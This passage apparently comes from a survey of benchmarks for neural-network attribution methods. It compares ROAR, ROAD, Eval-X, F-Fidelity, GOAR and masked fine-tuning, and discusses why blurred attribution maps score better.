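Leakage cannot be the only cause of the conflict. On CIFAR-10, the generative filling produced about half as much agreement as the linear filling, even though it hid the mask better. Either the linear filling also affects the rankings in some other way, or the generative filling introduces errors of its own, perhaps by adding features that weren't in the original image.

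Rong and colleagues also found that retraining made little difference to the rankings of attribution methods when removed pixels were filled in by noisy linear imputation, so their benchmark, ROAD (remove and debias), omits retraining.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Two tests can agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone does not show that either is right. Later work found that a bias toward blurred attribution maps remains with the new filling.

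Rong and colleagues write that "perfect agreement" between the two removal orders "might not even be desirable", because the orders may reveal different strengths. For instance, a method may be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at ordering the relevant ones. It would then deserve a high score when the least relevant pixels are removed first and a lower one when the most relevant are removed first. Forcing the two results to match would hide this difference.

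Researchers who use ROAD still report both removal orders, for this reason or similar ones. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* used ROAD in 2026 to check for leakage with three ImageNet classifiers. On all three, its new method had the best combined score and the best score when the least relevant pixels are removed first. The paper does not claim the best score when the most relevant pixels are removed first.

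### The baseline objection

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* argues against any change to the values that replace removed features. Many attribution methods define importance relative to a baseline. If the test represents missing features differently from that baseline, a method may score lower because it measures something different from the test.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can give a high score to a pixel in the middle of a white wall, because turning it from black to white changes the output. Noisy linear imputation replaces that pixel with the average of its white neighbours, so the image barely changes and the pixel counts as unimportant in the test. Both results are correct, because the first measures the pixel's importance relative to black and the second measures it relative to the value expected from its surroundings.

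The objection is strongest for methods such as Integrated Gradients and does not apply to the plain gradient, which has no baseline. It also applies to the original ROAR experiments, where Integrated Gradients used a black baseline but the test filled the removed pixels with the average colour. Using the same constant for both would avoid the mismatch, but a constant fill makes the mask visible again.

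*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* is especially critical of generative filling, because the experimenter no longer controls exactly what replaces the removed pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), which it cites as an example, accepts Rong and colleagues' diagnosis and describes leakage as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label. The two papers therefore disagree more about the remedy than about the problem. The retrained model can exploit the mask if the filling is visible, but a realistic filling makes it harder to say what the test has removed.

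## The cost of retraining and its cheaper substitutes

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of their 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 networks in all, of which 900 were for ImageNet. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, report that one ResNet-50 took about 20 hours to train on ImageNet with four V100 graphics processors. At that speed, training the 900 ImageNet networks on a single processor would take about eight years.

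### What retraining rules out

ROAR also needs an attribution map for every training image, or 1.28 million maps for ImageNet. A plain gradient map takes one backward pass through the network, and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* estimates that Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation. Averaging Integrated Gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image would take 750 gradients per map, or about a billion for all of ImageNet.

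Some attribution methods take far more computation. SHAP scores a feature by how much the output changes, on average, when that feature is added to a subset of the others. A text of 20 words has about a million subsets, and each further word doubles the number. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* describes ROAR as infeasible for SHAP for this reason. Approximations that sample the subsets need less computation. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* compares SHAP with other methods, but on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and Iris, a table of flower measurements.

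Large models are also harder to benchmark this way. The paper on text says ROAR would be difficult for T5, a large language model, because fine-tuning such a model is already hard. Fine-tuning has become easier since 2021, but the benchmark still requires many runs. The paper's experiments used nine masking levels between none and all, and took more than 3,000 training runs. This was feasible only because one model was small and the other, RoBERTa-base, needed only fine-tuning.

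Recursive ROAR also has to train its models in sequence, because each round uses the model from the round before. Ideally it would mask one word per round, since words masked together are chosen with the same scores and may include only some of the redundant ones. The hospital notes in one of the datasets average 2,267 words, so this would take over 2,000 models in succession. Masking a tenth of the words per round avoids this. In a check, masking one word at a time changed the results but not the conclusions.

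### Eval-X: one stand-in for every attribution method

In 2021, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed Eval-X, a test that requires retraining only once. It trains one stand-in model on randomly masked inputs and uses it to judge every attribution method. According to *GOAR*, training masks pixels with a probability of 50%. The paper that introduced Eval-X also showed how L2X can encode a digit in the choice of a single pixel.

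The stand-in learns to handle missing pixels, as a retrained model does in ROAR, but its training masks are random and so contain no information about the label. Suppose L2X keeps one particular pixel for every 3 and a different one for every 8. A model trained on those images can learn to identify the digit from the position of the kept pixel. The stand-in has had no chance to learn this, and the brightness of one pixel does not identify a digit, so its accuracy should be close to chance.

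Eval-X needs only one training run per dataset, or a few to average over random initializations, and it needs attribution maps only for the test images. But its training masks are all rather alike. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. If each is masked independently with a probability of 50%, an average of 512 are missing, with a standard deviation of 16, so nearly every training image loses between 45% and 55% of its pixels. A test that removes 10% or 90% of the pixels therefore still causes some distribution shift. So does a test that removes one solid object highlighted by an attribution map, because the random training masks remove scattered pixels.

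*GOAR* criticizes ROAR, Eval-X and ROAD for removing whole pixels, which it considers too crude. In its example, two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One attribution method scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. Only the first method matches the actual difference, but a classifier can tell the images apart until both of the first two pixels are removed, so the two methods get the same result. *GOAR* instead shifts each image along the direction of its attribution scores, uses a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) to make the result realistic, and then retrains the classifier. This takes more computation than retraining alone.

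### ROAD: no retraining at all

ROAD fills the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours and runs the original network on the resulting images. When Rong and colleagues timed the evaluation of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, ROAR took 3,903 seconds and ROAD took 33.

To check whether the shortcut changes the outcome, they ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining and computed the rank correlation between the two results:

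| Filling | Most relevant pixels removed first | Least relevant pixels removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Noisy linear | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Retraining makes little difference to the ranking with the linear filling, but produces an almost unrelated ranking with a constant filling. The result also holds on Food 101, where the rankings with and without retraining have a correlation of 0.81 under linear filling for both removal orders.

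These figures compare ROAD with a retrained test that uses the same linear filling. ROAD agrees less well with the original ROAR, which uses a constant filling. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, their correlation is 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Food 101. ROAD therefore approximates the corrected linear-filling test with less compute, and its rankings can differ from those in papers that used ROAR.

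The accuracies behind the rankings show how much distribution shift is left. These are for CIFAR-10 with the most relevant half of the pixels removed:

| Filling and network | SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad on guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, retrained (ROAR) | 74.95% | 73.37% |
| Constant, original network | 14.67% | 48.52% |
| Noisy linear, retrained | 67.52% | 70.47% |
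| Noisy linear, original network (ROAD) | 45.63% | 64.82% |

Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. With a constant filling, retraining reverses the ranking of the two methods. With the linear filling, SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients does better with or without retraining, but retraining cuts its lead from 19 points to 3.

For that method, the original network is 22 points less accurate than the retrained one on the same filled images, so much of its drop in accuracy does not come from missing information. When the least relevant half is removed instead, the two networks are almost equally accurate (80.97% against 81.31%). Some masks therefore disrupt the original network far more than others, a milder form of the deletion test's old weakness.

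ROAD's two removal orders also agree less consistently than its CIFAR-10 results suggest. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two orders' rankings of attribution methods is 0.58, compared with 0.01 for a constant filling without retraining. On Food 101, it is −0.03, compared with 0.32 for the constant filling. The Food 101 rankings are noisy because the accuracy curves are especially close together without retraining.

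*GOAR* notes that ROAD works only for images. In text, the average of the words on either side of a gap is not a plausible word.

### Vision transformers that drop patches

Jain and colleagues looked for a way to remove part of an image without filling it. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so it cannot accept an image with a real hole. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can remove a patch by dropping its token instead of filling the patch with a colour.

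Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking out patches for the ResNet and dropping tokens for the transformer. With a random half of the image missing, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which they call missingness bias. The transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. Using the average colour or random colours instead of black gave much the same result. Blurring reduced the bias but did not fully remove the information, because a viewer could still roughly make out the label of a completely blurred photograph.

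They then ran a deletion test whose correct result was partly known in advance. Deleting features in the order given by a network's own explanation should damage its predictions more than using a different network's explanation or a random order. They used LIME to produce the explanations and tested four rankings on each network: its own, one from a copy trained from another random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own ranking did the most damage, the copy's came second, and the other two did little.

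Next, they retrained both networks on images with a random half of the patches missing. The test now separated the four rankings on the ResNet as well, while the transformer's results hardly changed. They conclude that retraining is necessary for convolutional networks but not for vision transformers.

In their appendix, Jain and colleagues present this experiment as a comparison with ROAR, which they describe as retraining on images with random pixels blacked out. That description fits Eval-X better, because ROAR's masks come from the attribution method under test. The experiment shows that a transformer can handle missing patches without special training. Jain and colleagues did not run ROAR, so the experiment does not show whether ROAR would rank attribution methods in the same order.

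The mask's shape is still visible to the network after tokens are dropped, because the remaining tokens keep their position information. But the original network was never trained on these masks, so it could not have learned which mask shapes go with which class.

The main drawback is lower resolution. If a removed region covers any part of a patch, the whole token is dropped, so removing one pixel removes all 256 in its patch. The approach therefore suits methods that score regions rather than individual pixels. It also cannot test explanations of convolutional networks.

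### Masking as part of fine-tuning

Masked language models such as RoBERTa already have a symbol for a missing word, because they learn by guessing hidden words in a large body of text. However, this training usually hides only 12% or 15% of the words, and a model may forget what the symbol means when it is fine-tuned on complete texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, therefore made masking part of the fine-tuning:

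1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch intact.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random.
3. Use both an intact and a masked copy of the validation data to decide when to stop training.
4. Test an attribution method as in Recursive ROAR, but keep the same model throughout.

Drawing a new rate for each text trains the model on every level of masking, which a fixed rate of 50% would not. The model tested is the same one that users get.

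Madsen and colleagues applied this method to RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy on intact texts was no lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. On fully masked texts, the ordinary models did worse than always picking the most common class, while the models trained with this method about matched that baseline.

They also tested directly for distribution shift. The test records the network's internal values for randomly masked validation texts, then checks whether texts masked by an attribution method produce unusual values. Ordinary models usually failed once masking began, and models with masked fine-tuning almost always passed. A pass means only that the test found no shift. ROAR also assumes that the model can handle masked inputs, but earlier work with ROAR had not checked this.

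The scores can be set beside those from Recursive ROAR. They are RACU values, so higher is better:

| Method | Film reviews, masked fine-tuning | Film reviews, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4% | 26.1% | 96.3% | 57.8% |
| Gradient times input | 23.5% | 18.6% | 92.0% | 48.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.3% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 42.0% |

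On film reviews, both tests rank the three methods in the same order. On the artificial texts of bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR ranks the gradient clearly first, but with masked fine-tuning the three methods score too closely to separate. All scores are higher with masked fine-tuning. This could mean that the explanations are more faithful, or that a fixed model cannot switch to redundant words or learn from the mask as a retrained one can. Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect for similar reasons.

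Some methods score far above 100%. Leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and records the change in the output, reaches 171.3% on film reviews when it keeps the sign of the change. RACU treats the accuracy on fully masked texts as the lowest possible, but a fixed model can do worse. If a negative review mentions a great cast and a dull plot, masking "dull" leaves only praise, and the model confidently labels the review positive.

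The method with the highest score on film reviews, 187.3%, searches for the masking order that lowers performance most. It optimises the same quantity the test measures, so its score shows that the search works but is weak evidence of anything else. Madsen and colleagues see optimising the test directly as an advantage, because the test takes little compute and so lets them search for faithful explanations.

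Masked fine-tuning can take about twice as many passes through the training data. It was also unstable for the larger RoBERTa on two artificial datasets, where up to three runs in five failed to converge. It has to happen before the model goes into use, so it cannot test explanations of a model already fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

Most chatbots are causal language models, which predict the next word and have no mask symbol to stand for a missing one. Madsen and colleagues leave these models to future work but suggest two approaches. Developers could put mask symbols into the input at random during training, or a user could tell the model in the prompt that parts of the text are redacted. The second approach needs no training, but a model may still treat a redaction as a clue.

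### F-Fidelity: small removals and known noise

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model once, on inputs with up to 10% of the features masked at random. To test an attribution method, they take the $s$ features it scores highest and remove a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input. They repeat the removal 50 times per input and average the fall in accuracy.

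For an image of 1,000 pixels, the test removes at most 100 pixels at a time. If $s$ is 100, it removes half of the top 100 pixels, which is 50. If $s$ is 400, half would be 200, which is over the limit, so it removes only 100 of the top 400. The test therefore never masks more pixels than the copy's training did.

The fine-tuning makes a large difference for image models. On CIFAR-100, masking 10% of the pixels lowered the original ResNet's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at about 73%. A vision transformer also lost about 10 points when the missing pixels were set to zero, so its resistance to missing features depends partly on dropping tokens.

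Zheng and colleagues also devised a way to check the tests. They made five worse versions of a reasonable attribution map by adding increasing amounts of random noise. A good test should rank the six maps by their noise. When the test removes the top features, more noise should mean a smaller fall in accuracy, so the ideal rank correlation between the two is −1. A correlation of +1 means the test ranked the maps in reverse order.

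| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Limited removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost perfectly backwards on CIFAR-100 and mostly backwards on Tiny ImageNet, where the deletion test it was meant to improve on ranked them nearly correctly. Zheng and colleagues blame ROAR's errors on class information leakage and possible trouble with training, but the experiment does not separate the two.

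The check assumes that noise makes a map worse. If the original map were worse than random, as many were in the 2019 results, adding noise would improve it and the backwards ranking would be correct. This is unlikely, because every test in the table, including ROAR, ranked the maps correctly in the reverse test, where the networks kept only the top features.

Much of F-Fidelity's success comes from limiting how much of the input it removes. The version without fine-tuning, which Zheng and colleagues adapted from earlier work on graphs, does equally well in three of the four columns. Fine-tuning makes a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where even F-Fidelity's correlation is well short of −1.

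On sensor data from a boiler, by contrast, ROAR did well when it removed the top features (a correlation of −0.99) but poorly when it kept them (0.36, where 1 is ideal). F-Fidelity reached −1.00 and 0.86 in the same two tests.

F-Fidelity saves more time over ROAR as the number of attribution methods grows. For two methods on Tiny ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues report 7,378 seconds for ROAR and 4,026 for F-Fidelity. The F-Fidelity total includes 2,925 seconds of fine-tuning, which happens only once. At these rates, ten methods would take about ten hours with ROAR and a little over two with F-Fidelity. The ROAR figure appears to include only one training run per method, so a full test with several removal levels would take much longer.

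Heavier masking during fine-tuning makes the copy more robust but lowers its agreement with the original model's predictions, so Zheng and colleagues chose 10% masking as a compromise.

### Choosing a substitute

| Test | Extra training | Suitable models or data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-X | One stand-in model | Data with maskable features | Tests a stand-in, which may not cope with unusual masks |
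| ROAD | None | Images | Some distribution shift remains |
| Dropping patches | None | Vision transformers | Cannot remove single pixels |
| Masked fine-tuning | One longer fine-tuning | Masked language models | Has to happen before the model goes into use |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy | Images, time series and text | Tests a copy, with at most 10% removed at a time |

None of the five trains a network on masks from the attribution method under test. This avoids most of the computation and also prevents the network from learning which mask shapes go with which class. But masks from an attribution method differ from random ones, so a network that performs well with random masks may still perform poorly with attribution masks. Of the work described here, only Madsen and colleagues' includes a statistical test for this.

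For some models, the ordinary deletion test works without retraining or a substitute for it. Zheng and colleagues suggest first measuring how much accuracy a model loses when a few random features are masked. On a set of film reviews, masking 10% of the words lowered a small text model's accuracy only from 82.45% to 79.82%. When they added noise to explanations of that model, the deletion test ranked the explanations correctly without retraining. They did not run ROAR on text, so the experiment does not show whether retraining would have made the ranking worse.

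## Why blurred attribution maps score better

Smoothing an attribution map can improve its ROAR score, even though smoothing doesn't use the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* gave an early sign of this. The paper introduced InputIBA, which adds noise to an image and searches for the parts that must stay clean for the network to keep its prediction. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, InputIBA's detailed maps did slightly worse than the smooth maps from Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which uses a smooth mask to find the region a prediction depends on. After smoothing, InputIBA's maps did about as well as those from the other two methods.

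Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) had reported a similar result in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. Their method switches off the neurons that contribute least to a prediction and then computes the gradient. One version scores the pixels directly and produces grainy maps. Another scores a later layer of the network and enlarges the result, producing smooth maps. Only the smooth version beat Grad-CAM in ROAR. The paper suggests that a grainy map leaves parts of each important feature visible to the retrained network, while a smooth map covers the whole feature.

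Neither paper treated this as a fault in the test. Song and colleagues did in 2023.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Song and colleagues began with two ways of removing pixels at random. One removes scattered pixels, like the random control in the original ROAR. The other removes a single rectangle of the same total area, at a random position. These are the accuracies of retrained ResNet-50 networks on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species:

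| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Covering a tenth of the photograph with a rectangle lowers the retrained network's accuracy more than removing 70% of the pixels individually. Neither procedure depends on the network or the photograph, so neither reveals what the network relied on. If they were treated as attribution methods, ROAR would still score the rectangle as far more faithful.

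The difference comes from redundancy between neighbouring pixels. When a random 90% of the pixels are missing, about 92% of the missing ones still have a remaining pixel within two steps, counting diagonal steps. The network can learn to guess the missing values from these nearby pixels. If a square hole instead covers half of a 224 by 224 photograph, the pixel in the middle is about 79 steps from the nearest remaining pixel.

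*VIMPAC* (2021), a paper on training networks with partly hidden video, found the same contrast without a classifier. It divided clips into small patches, hid some of them and filled each gap by copying the nearest visible patch. With 45% of the patches hidden at random, a viewer could still recognise that a clip showed someone petting a cat, but this was much harder when the hidden patches formed blocks.

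Methods that remove solid regions therefore beat the usual random baseline more easily than methods that remove scattered pixels. A fairer control for Grad-CAM, for example, would remove random regions about as large and smooth as those Grad-CAM removes.

### Less information, better score

Song and colleagues used two simple filters to smooth attribution maps. The Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and the max-pooling filter replaces each score with the highest one in its neighbourhood.

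For example, suppose a row of six pixels has the scores 0, 9, 1, 0, 8 and 0, and the test removes the three highest-scoring pixels. These are the second, third and fifth, and each has a surviving neighbour. Max-pooling over windows of three pixels changes the scores to 9, 9, 9, 8, 8 and 8. The test now removes the first three pixels, which form a solid block.

Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. A photocopy of a letter, for instance, cannot reveal more about the writer than the letter does. Let $E$ stand for the attribution method applied to a particular network, $A$ for the map it produces, $\tilde{A}$ for the smoothed map and $X$ for the image. Since the filter uses only the map,

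$$I(E;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(E;A \mid X)$$

For any given image, smoothing an attribution map cannot add information about the network or the attribution method. If ROAR measured this information, smoothing could not improve the map's score.

Song and colleagues conjecture that processing can reduce this information and still improve the ROAR score. For example, suppose a table has two columns. Column 1 always equals the label, and column 2 matches it in 80% of rows. Model A uses only column 1, and model B uses only column 2. A faithful attribution method ranks column 1 first for model A and column 2 first for model B.

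Now add a processing step that ignores the ranking it receives and always puts column 1 first. ROAR removes the top column and trains a new model on the other one:

| Model explained | Accuracy with the faithful ranking | Accuracy with the processed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 100% | 80% |

If both models are equally likely, the faithful ranking contains one bit of information about which model it explains, while the processed ranking contains none because it is always the same. The processed ranking is also wrong for model B, which ignores column 1. Yet it gets the better ROAR score, because removing column 1 destroys more information about the label.

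### The blurring experiments

Song and colleagues then tested the two filters on real attribution maps. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ResNet-50 for CUB-200. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels and averaged each result over five trials. The attribution methods included the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and Grad-CAM, mostly with squared scores.

Under ROAR, blurring the attribution maps generally lowered the retrained model's accuracy, which counts as a better score. The size of the drop varied with the dataset, the attribution method and the share of pixels removed. The effect was strongest on CUB-200, which has the largest photographs of the three datasets.

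The results under ROAD were similar. ROAD hides the mask better, but it fills gaps from neighbouring pixels and so depends on the same redundancy. It restores an isolated pixel quite accurately but turns a large hole into a featureless blur. A retrained network in ROAR has to learn to recover missing information from nearby pixels, and ROAD has this step built in, so there was little reason to expect ROAD to remove this bias.

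Song and colleagues measured a map's roughness by its total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a mask, this is the number of places where a removed pixel borders a remaining one. In the row of six pixels above, max-pooling reduces the number of these borders from four to one.

For maps that had not gone through either filter, a straight line was fitted to accuracy after retraining against total variation, which measures how rough a method's masks are. Each dataset and level of removal had its own fit, with one point per attribution method. Roughness explained between 83% and 96% of the variance in accuracy, so most of the ROAR ranking could have been predicted from roughness alone.

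The blurring experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation that smoothness causes good scores, because it changes the smoothness of a map while the network, the image and the attribution method stay the same. The correlation could also arise because a method that correctly finds objects will produce smooth masks, since objects are solid.

Grad-CAM is an exception, since the filters had no consistent effect on its scores. This fits the explanation, because Grad-CAM's maps are enlarged from a small grid and have little roughness for a filter to remove.

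In Zheng and colleagues' check on CIFAR-100, adding noise to Grad-CAM maps improved their ROAR scores. If ROAR favors smooth maps, the noise should have worsened the scores, because it makes maps rougher. Class information leakage may be responsible. The outline of a smooth Grad-CAM mask could reveal the class, and noise would break up that outline. If so, smoothness can help a method's score by destroying more of the image and hurt it by letting the mask reveal the class, and which effect is larger varies from case to case.

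All this evidence comes from images. Song and colleagues point out that other kinds of data, such as time series and graphs, also contain redundant features, but they did not test whether these produce a similar bias. The columns of a table usually have no natural order, so blurring attributions across neighboring columns would not make sense.

Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure such as total variation next to ROAR and ROAD scores, so that readers can see how much of a method's advantage its smoothness might explain. They do not advise against using either benchmark.

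### Can blurring repair a map?

The data processing inequality implies that blurring an attribution map cannot add information. Blurring does not always remove information, since some blurs are reversible in principle. Even when it does, the blurred map is not necessarily a worse explanation, because a summary can be more useful than the data behind it. For example, the average of ten thermometer readings contains no more information about the temperature than the full list, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than any single reading.

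In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) argue that blurring removes errors from gradient maps. They found that these maps contain much more fine detail than maps from methods that only observe the network's outputs. They traced much of this detail to max-pooling layers, which pass on only the highest value in each small region. On the way back through such a layer, the gradient returns only to the position of that value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern comes largely from the architecture. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the pattern.

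Their remedy, FORGrad, removes detail finer than a certain cut-off from the gradient. They evaluated it without retraining, by combining a deletion test with an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance. These are the combined scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Method | Original | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
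| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

These gains are weaker evidence than they look, partly because Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise this same score, though on different images. The deletion and insertion tests may also favour solid regions for the same reason as ROAR, and Song and colleagues expect their objection to apply to every test that alters the input. Filtering made almost no difference on a third measure, which compares the attribution scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the measure having the opposite bias, because random maps with more fine detail did better on it.

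Another finding comes from a test that does not remove pixels in order of importance. A gradient should predict how the network's output responds to a small change in the image. Muzellec and colleagues found that a gradient with its fine detail filtered out does this almost as well as the original, so the fine detail contributes little even to the task that gradients are designed for.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that blurring also helps maps locate the right part of a picture. The test arranges several images in a grid, and a good map for one class should highlight the cell containing that class. Blurring greatly improved the results on VGG-11 for both Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. It did not help the gradient multiplied by the input on ResNet-18, probably because of that network's normalisation layers. In a related test,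 blurring lowered the scores somewhat because importance spilled into neighbouring cells.

Blurring probably makes some gradient maps more accurate, but ROAR cannot measure by how much. The score could also improve because the removed pixels form more contiguous regions. The random rectangles show that removing contiguous regions can improve the score substantially without any attribution method.

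### Methods that remove whole objects

This changes how to interpret the 2019 success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects. Hooker and colleagues compared them with removing randomly scattered pixels, the weakest possible baseline for a method that removes contiguous regions.

The smoothness of the resulting maps may also explain why squaring and averaging gradients work so well together. Suppose four neighbouring pixels on a bird's wing have gradients of +2, −2, +2 and −2. A signed ranking removes the first and third pixels early and the other two late, so the network can infer the missing pixels from the remaining ones. Squaring gives all four pixels a score of 4, so the benchmark removes them together. It also keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling when they are averaged. Averaging over noisy copies of the image then evens out the remaining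 differences between neighbouring scores, which would otherwise leave the map grainy.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the FORGrad results. Filtering helped the gradient and SmoothGrad a great deal but left SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad almost unchanged, as we would expect if the maps from the last two methods had little harmful fine detail to remove.

The two methods' lead over the basic methods on ROAR comes partly from the shape of the regions they remove, and the 2019 experiments cannot separate this effect from a difference in faithfulness. A comparison with random solid regions at every level of removal would have been more informative. The two methods may still be right to highlight a whole bird, for example, because a network that classifies birds probably does rely on the bird.

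### The geometric objection

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* gives a geometric reason for shifting images instead of removing pixels. It treats each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Setting a pixel to a constant moves the point along one axis, but the difference between two classes may lie in a direction that combines many axes.

Suppose a dataset has two classes, each with one two-pixel image, at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Setting the first pixel to zero moves the images to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which a new classifier can still tell apart, so ROAR has to remove both pixels before accuracy falls. Describing the same images by the sum and difference of their pixels gives $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and setting the first number to zero makes them identical. The points have the same geometry in both descriptions, but ROAR gives different results.

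How much this objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. *GOAR* concedes that removing pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels. Most heatmap users want such a ranking and have no reason to care how the test would behave with sums and differences. The objection matters more if the attribution map is supposed to describe a pattern that the network detects.

GOAR works as follows:

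1. Compute the attribution map $v$ for each image $x$.
2. Subtract the map from the image, which gives $x - v$. Repeat this with maps scaled to different strengths.
3. Add a little random noise to the result and use a diffusion model to remove it, which makes the altered image look like the rest of the dataset again.
4. Retrain the classifier on the altered images at each strength.
5. Count how many images the retrained classifiers have misclassified at any strength so far.

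In the two-pixel example, a perfect map is $(1, 1)$ for the first image and $(-1, -1)$ for the other. Subtracting each map from its image gives $(0, 0)$, so the classes are indistinguishable after a single step.

The last step needs a cumulative count because a larger shift separates the classes again. Subtracting twice the map moves each image to where the other one started, so a retrained classifier would learn the new positions and reach full accuracy. But a cumulative count never falls, so chance errors also add up as the strength increases. GOAR therefore needs its control, which shifts images in random directions.

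### GOAR's results

The main demonstration uses artificial data with 64 features. Every feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with some random variation. The gradient of a trained network points along the difference between the classes, so it can serve as the correct attribution. The experiment mixes this gradient with increasing random noise. GOAR's scores get steadily worse as noise increases, while ROAR and ROAD give the same result at every noise level.

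The pixel-based tests fail here because the features are redundant. If the variance of each feature is 0.3, a single feature is enough for about 97% accuracy, so almost all of them must be removed before a retrained model's accuracy falls noticeably. But the demonstration is also unfair to ROAR. All 64 features are equally informative, so no ranking of them is better than any other, and a test of rankings should find no difference. The experiment shows that ROAR cannot measure how accurately a map points in a particular direction, but not that it would miss a difference between a good ranking and a bad one.

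A second comparison uses OpenXAI, a benchmark that explains simple models whose workings are known, such as logistic regressions. It scores attribution methods by how well they match the known importance of each feature. A good test should favour the same methods. The following are the correlations with one of OpenXAI's six criteria, the overlap between the top features in the attribution and in the correct answer:

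| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Heloc (credit risk) | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

GOAR also had the highest correlation in almost every combination of dataset and criterion. The negative values mean that ROAR and Eval-X tended to give higher scores to methods that disagreed with the known answer.

This is GOAR's best evidence, although the answer key is biased toward the plain gradient. The key is based on a logistic regression's coefficients, and the gradient of the class score is the list of those coefficients, so the two match by definition. Integrated Gradients multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from a baseline, so it can differ from the key without being wrong. GOAR probably has the same bias, because moving an input against the gradient is the most direct way to change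 a linear model's output.

On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, ROAR and ROAD hardly separated the attribution methods and rated all of them below the random control, much as in 2019. GOAR separated them clearly, both on these datasets and on three small tables of iris, raisin and wine measurements. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best throughout, although both had done worse than random removal in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. These datasets have no known correct answer, so a clear separation does not prove that the order is right.

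### What the diffusion model adds and costs

Without the diffusion model, GOAR lost its advantage, and every attribution method again did worse than the random control. The gradients of the retrained networks showed grid-like patterns that were absent from those of networks trained on normal images. The retrained networks had apparently learned to recognise traces of the subtracted maps, which leaked class information even though the images had no holes.

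The diffusion model may not remove all such traces. *GOAR* acknowledges that the model can struggle with smooth, gradual patterns because they do not look like noise. A blurred attribution map would leave this kind of pattern behind. If a retrained network can infer the class from this pattern, GOAR would penalise the smooth maps that ROAR rewards. The paper's experiments did not include Grad-CAM or any other coarse method, so they cannot show whether this happens.

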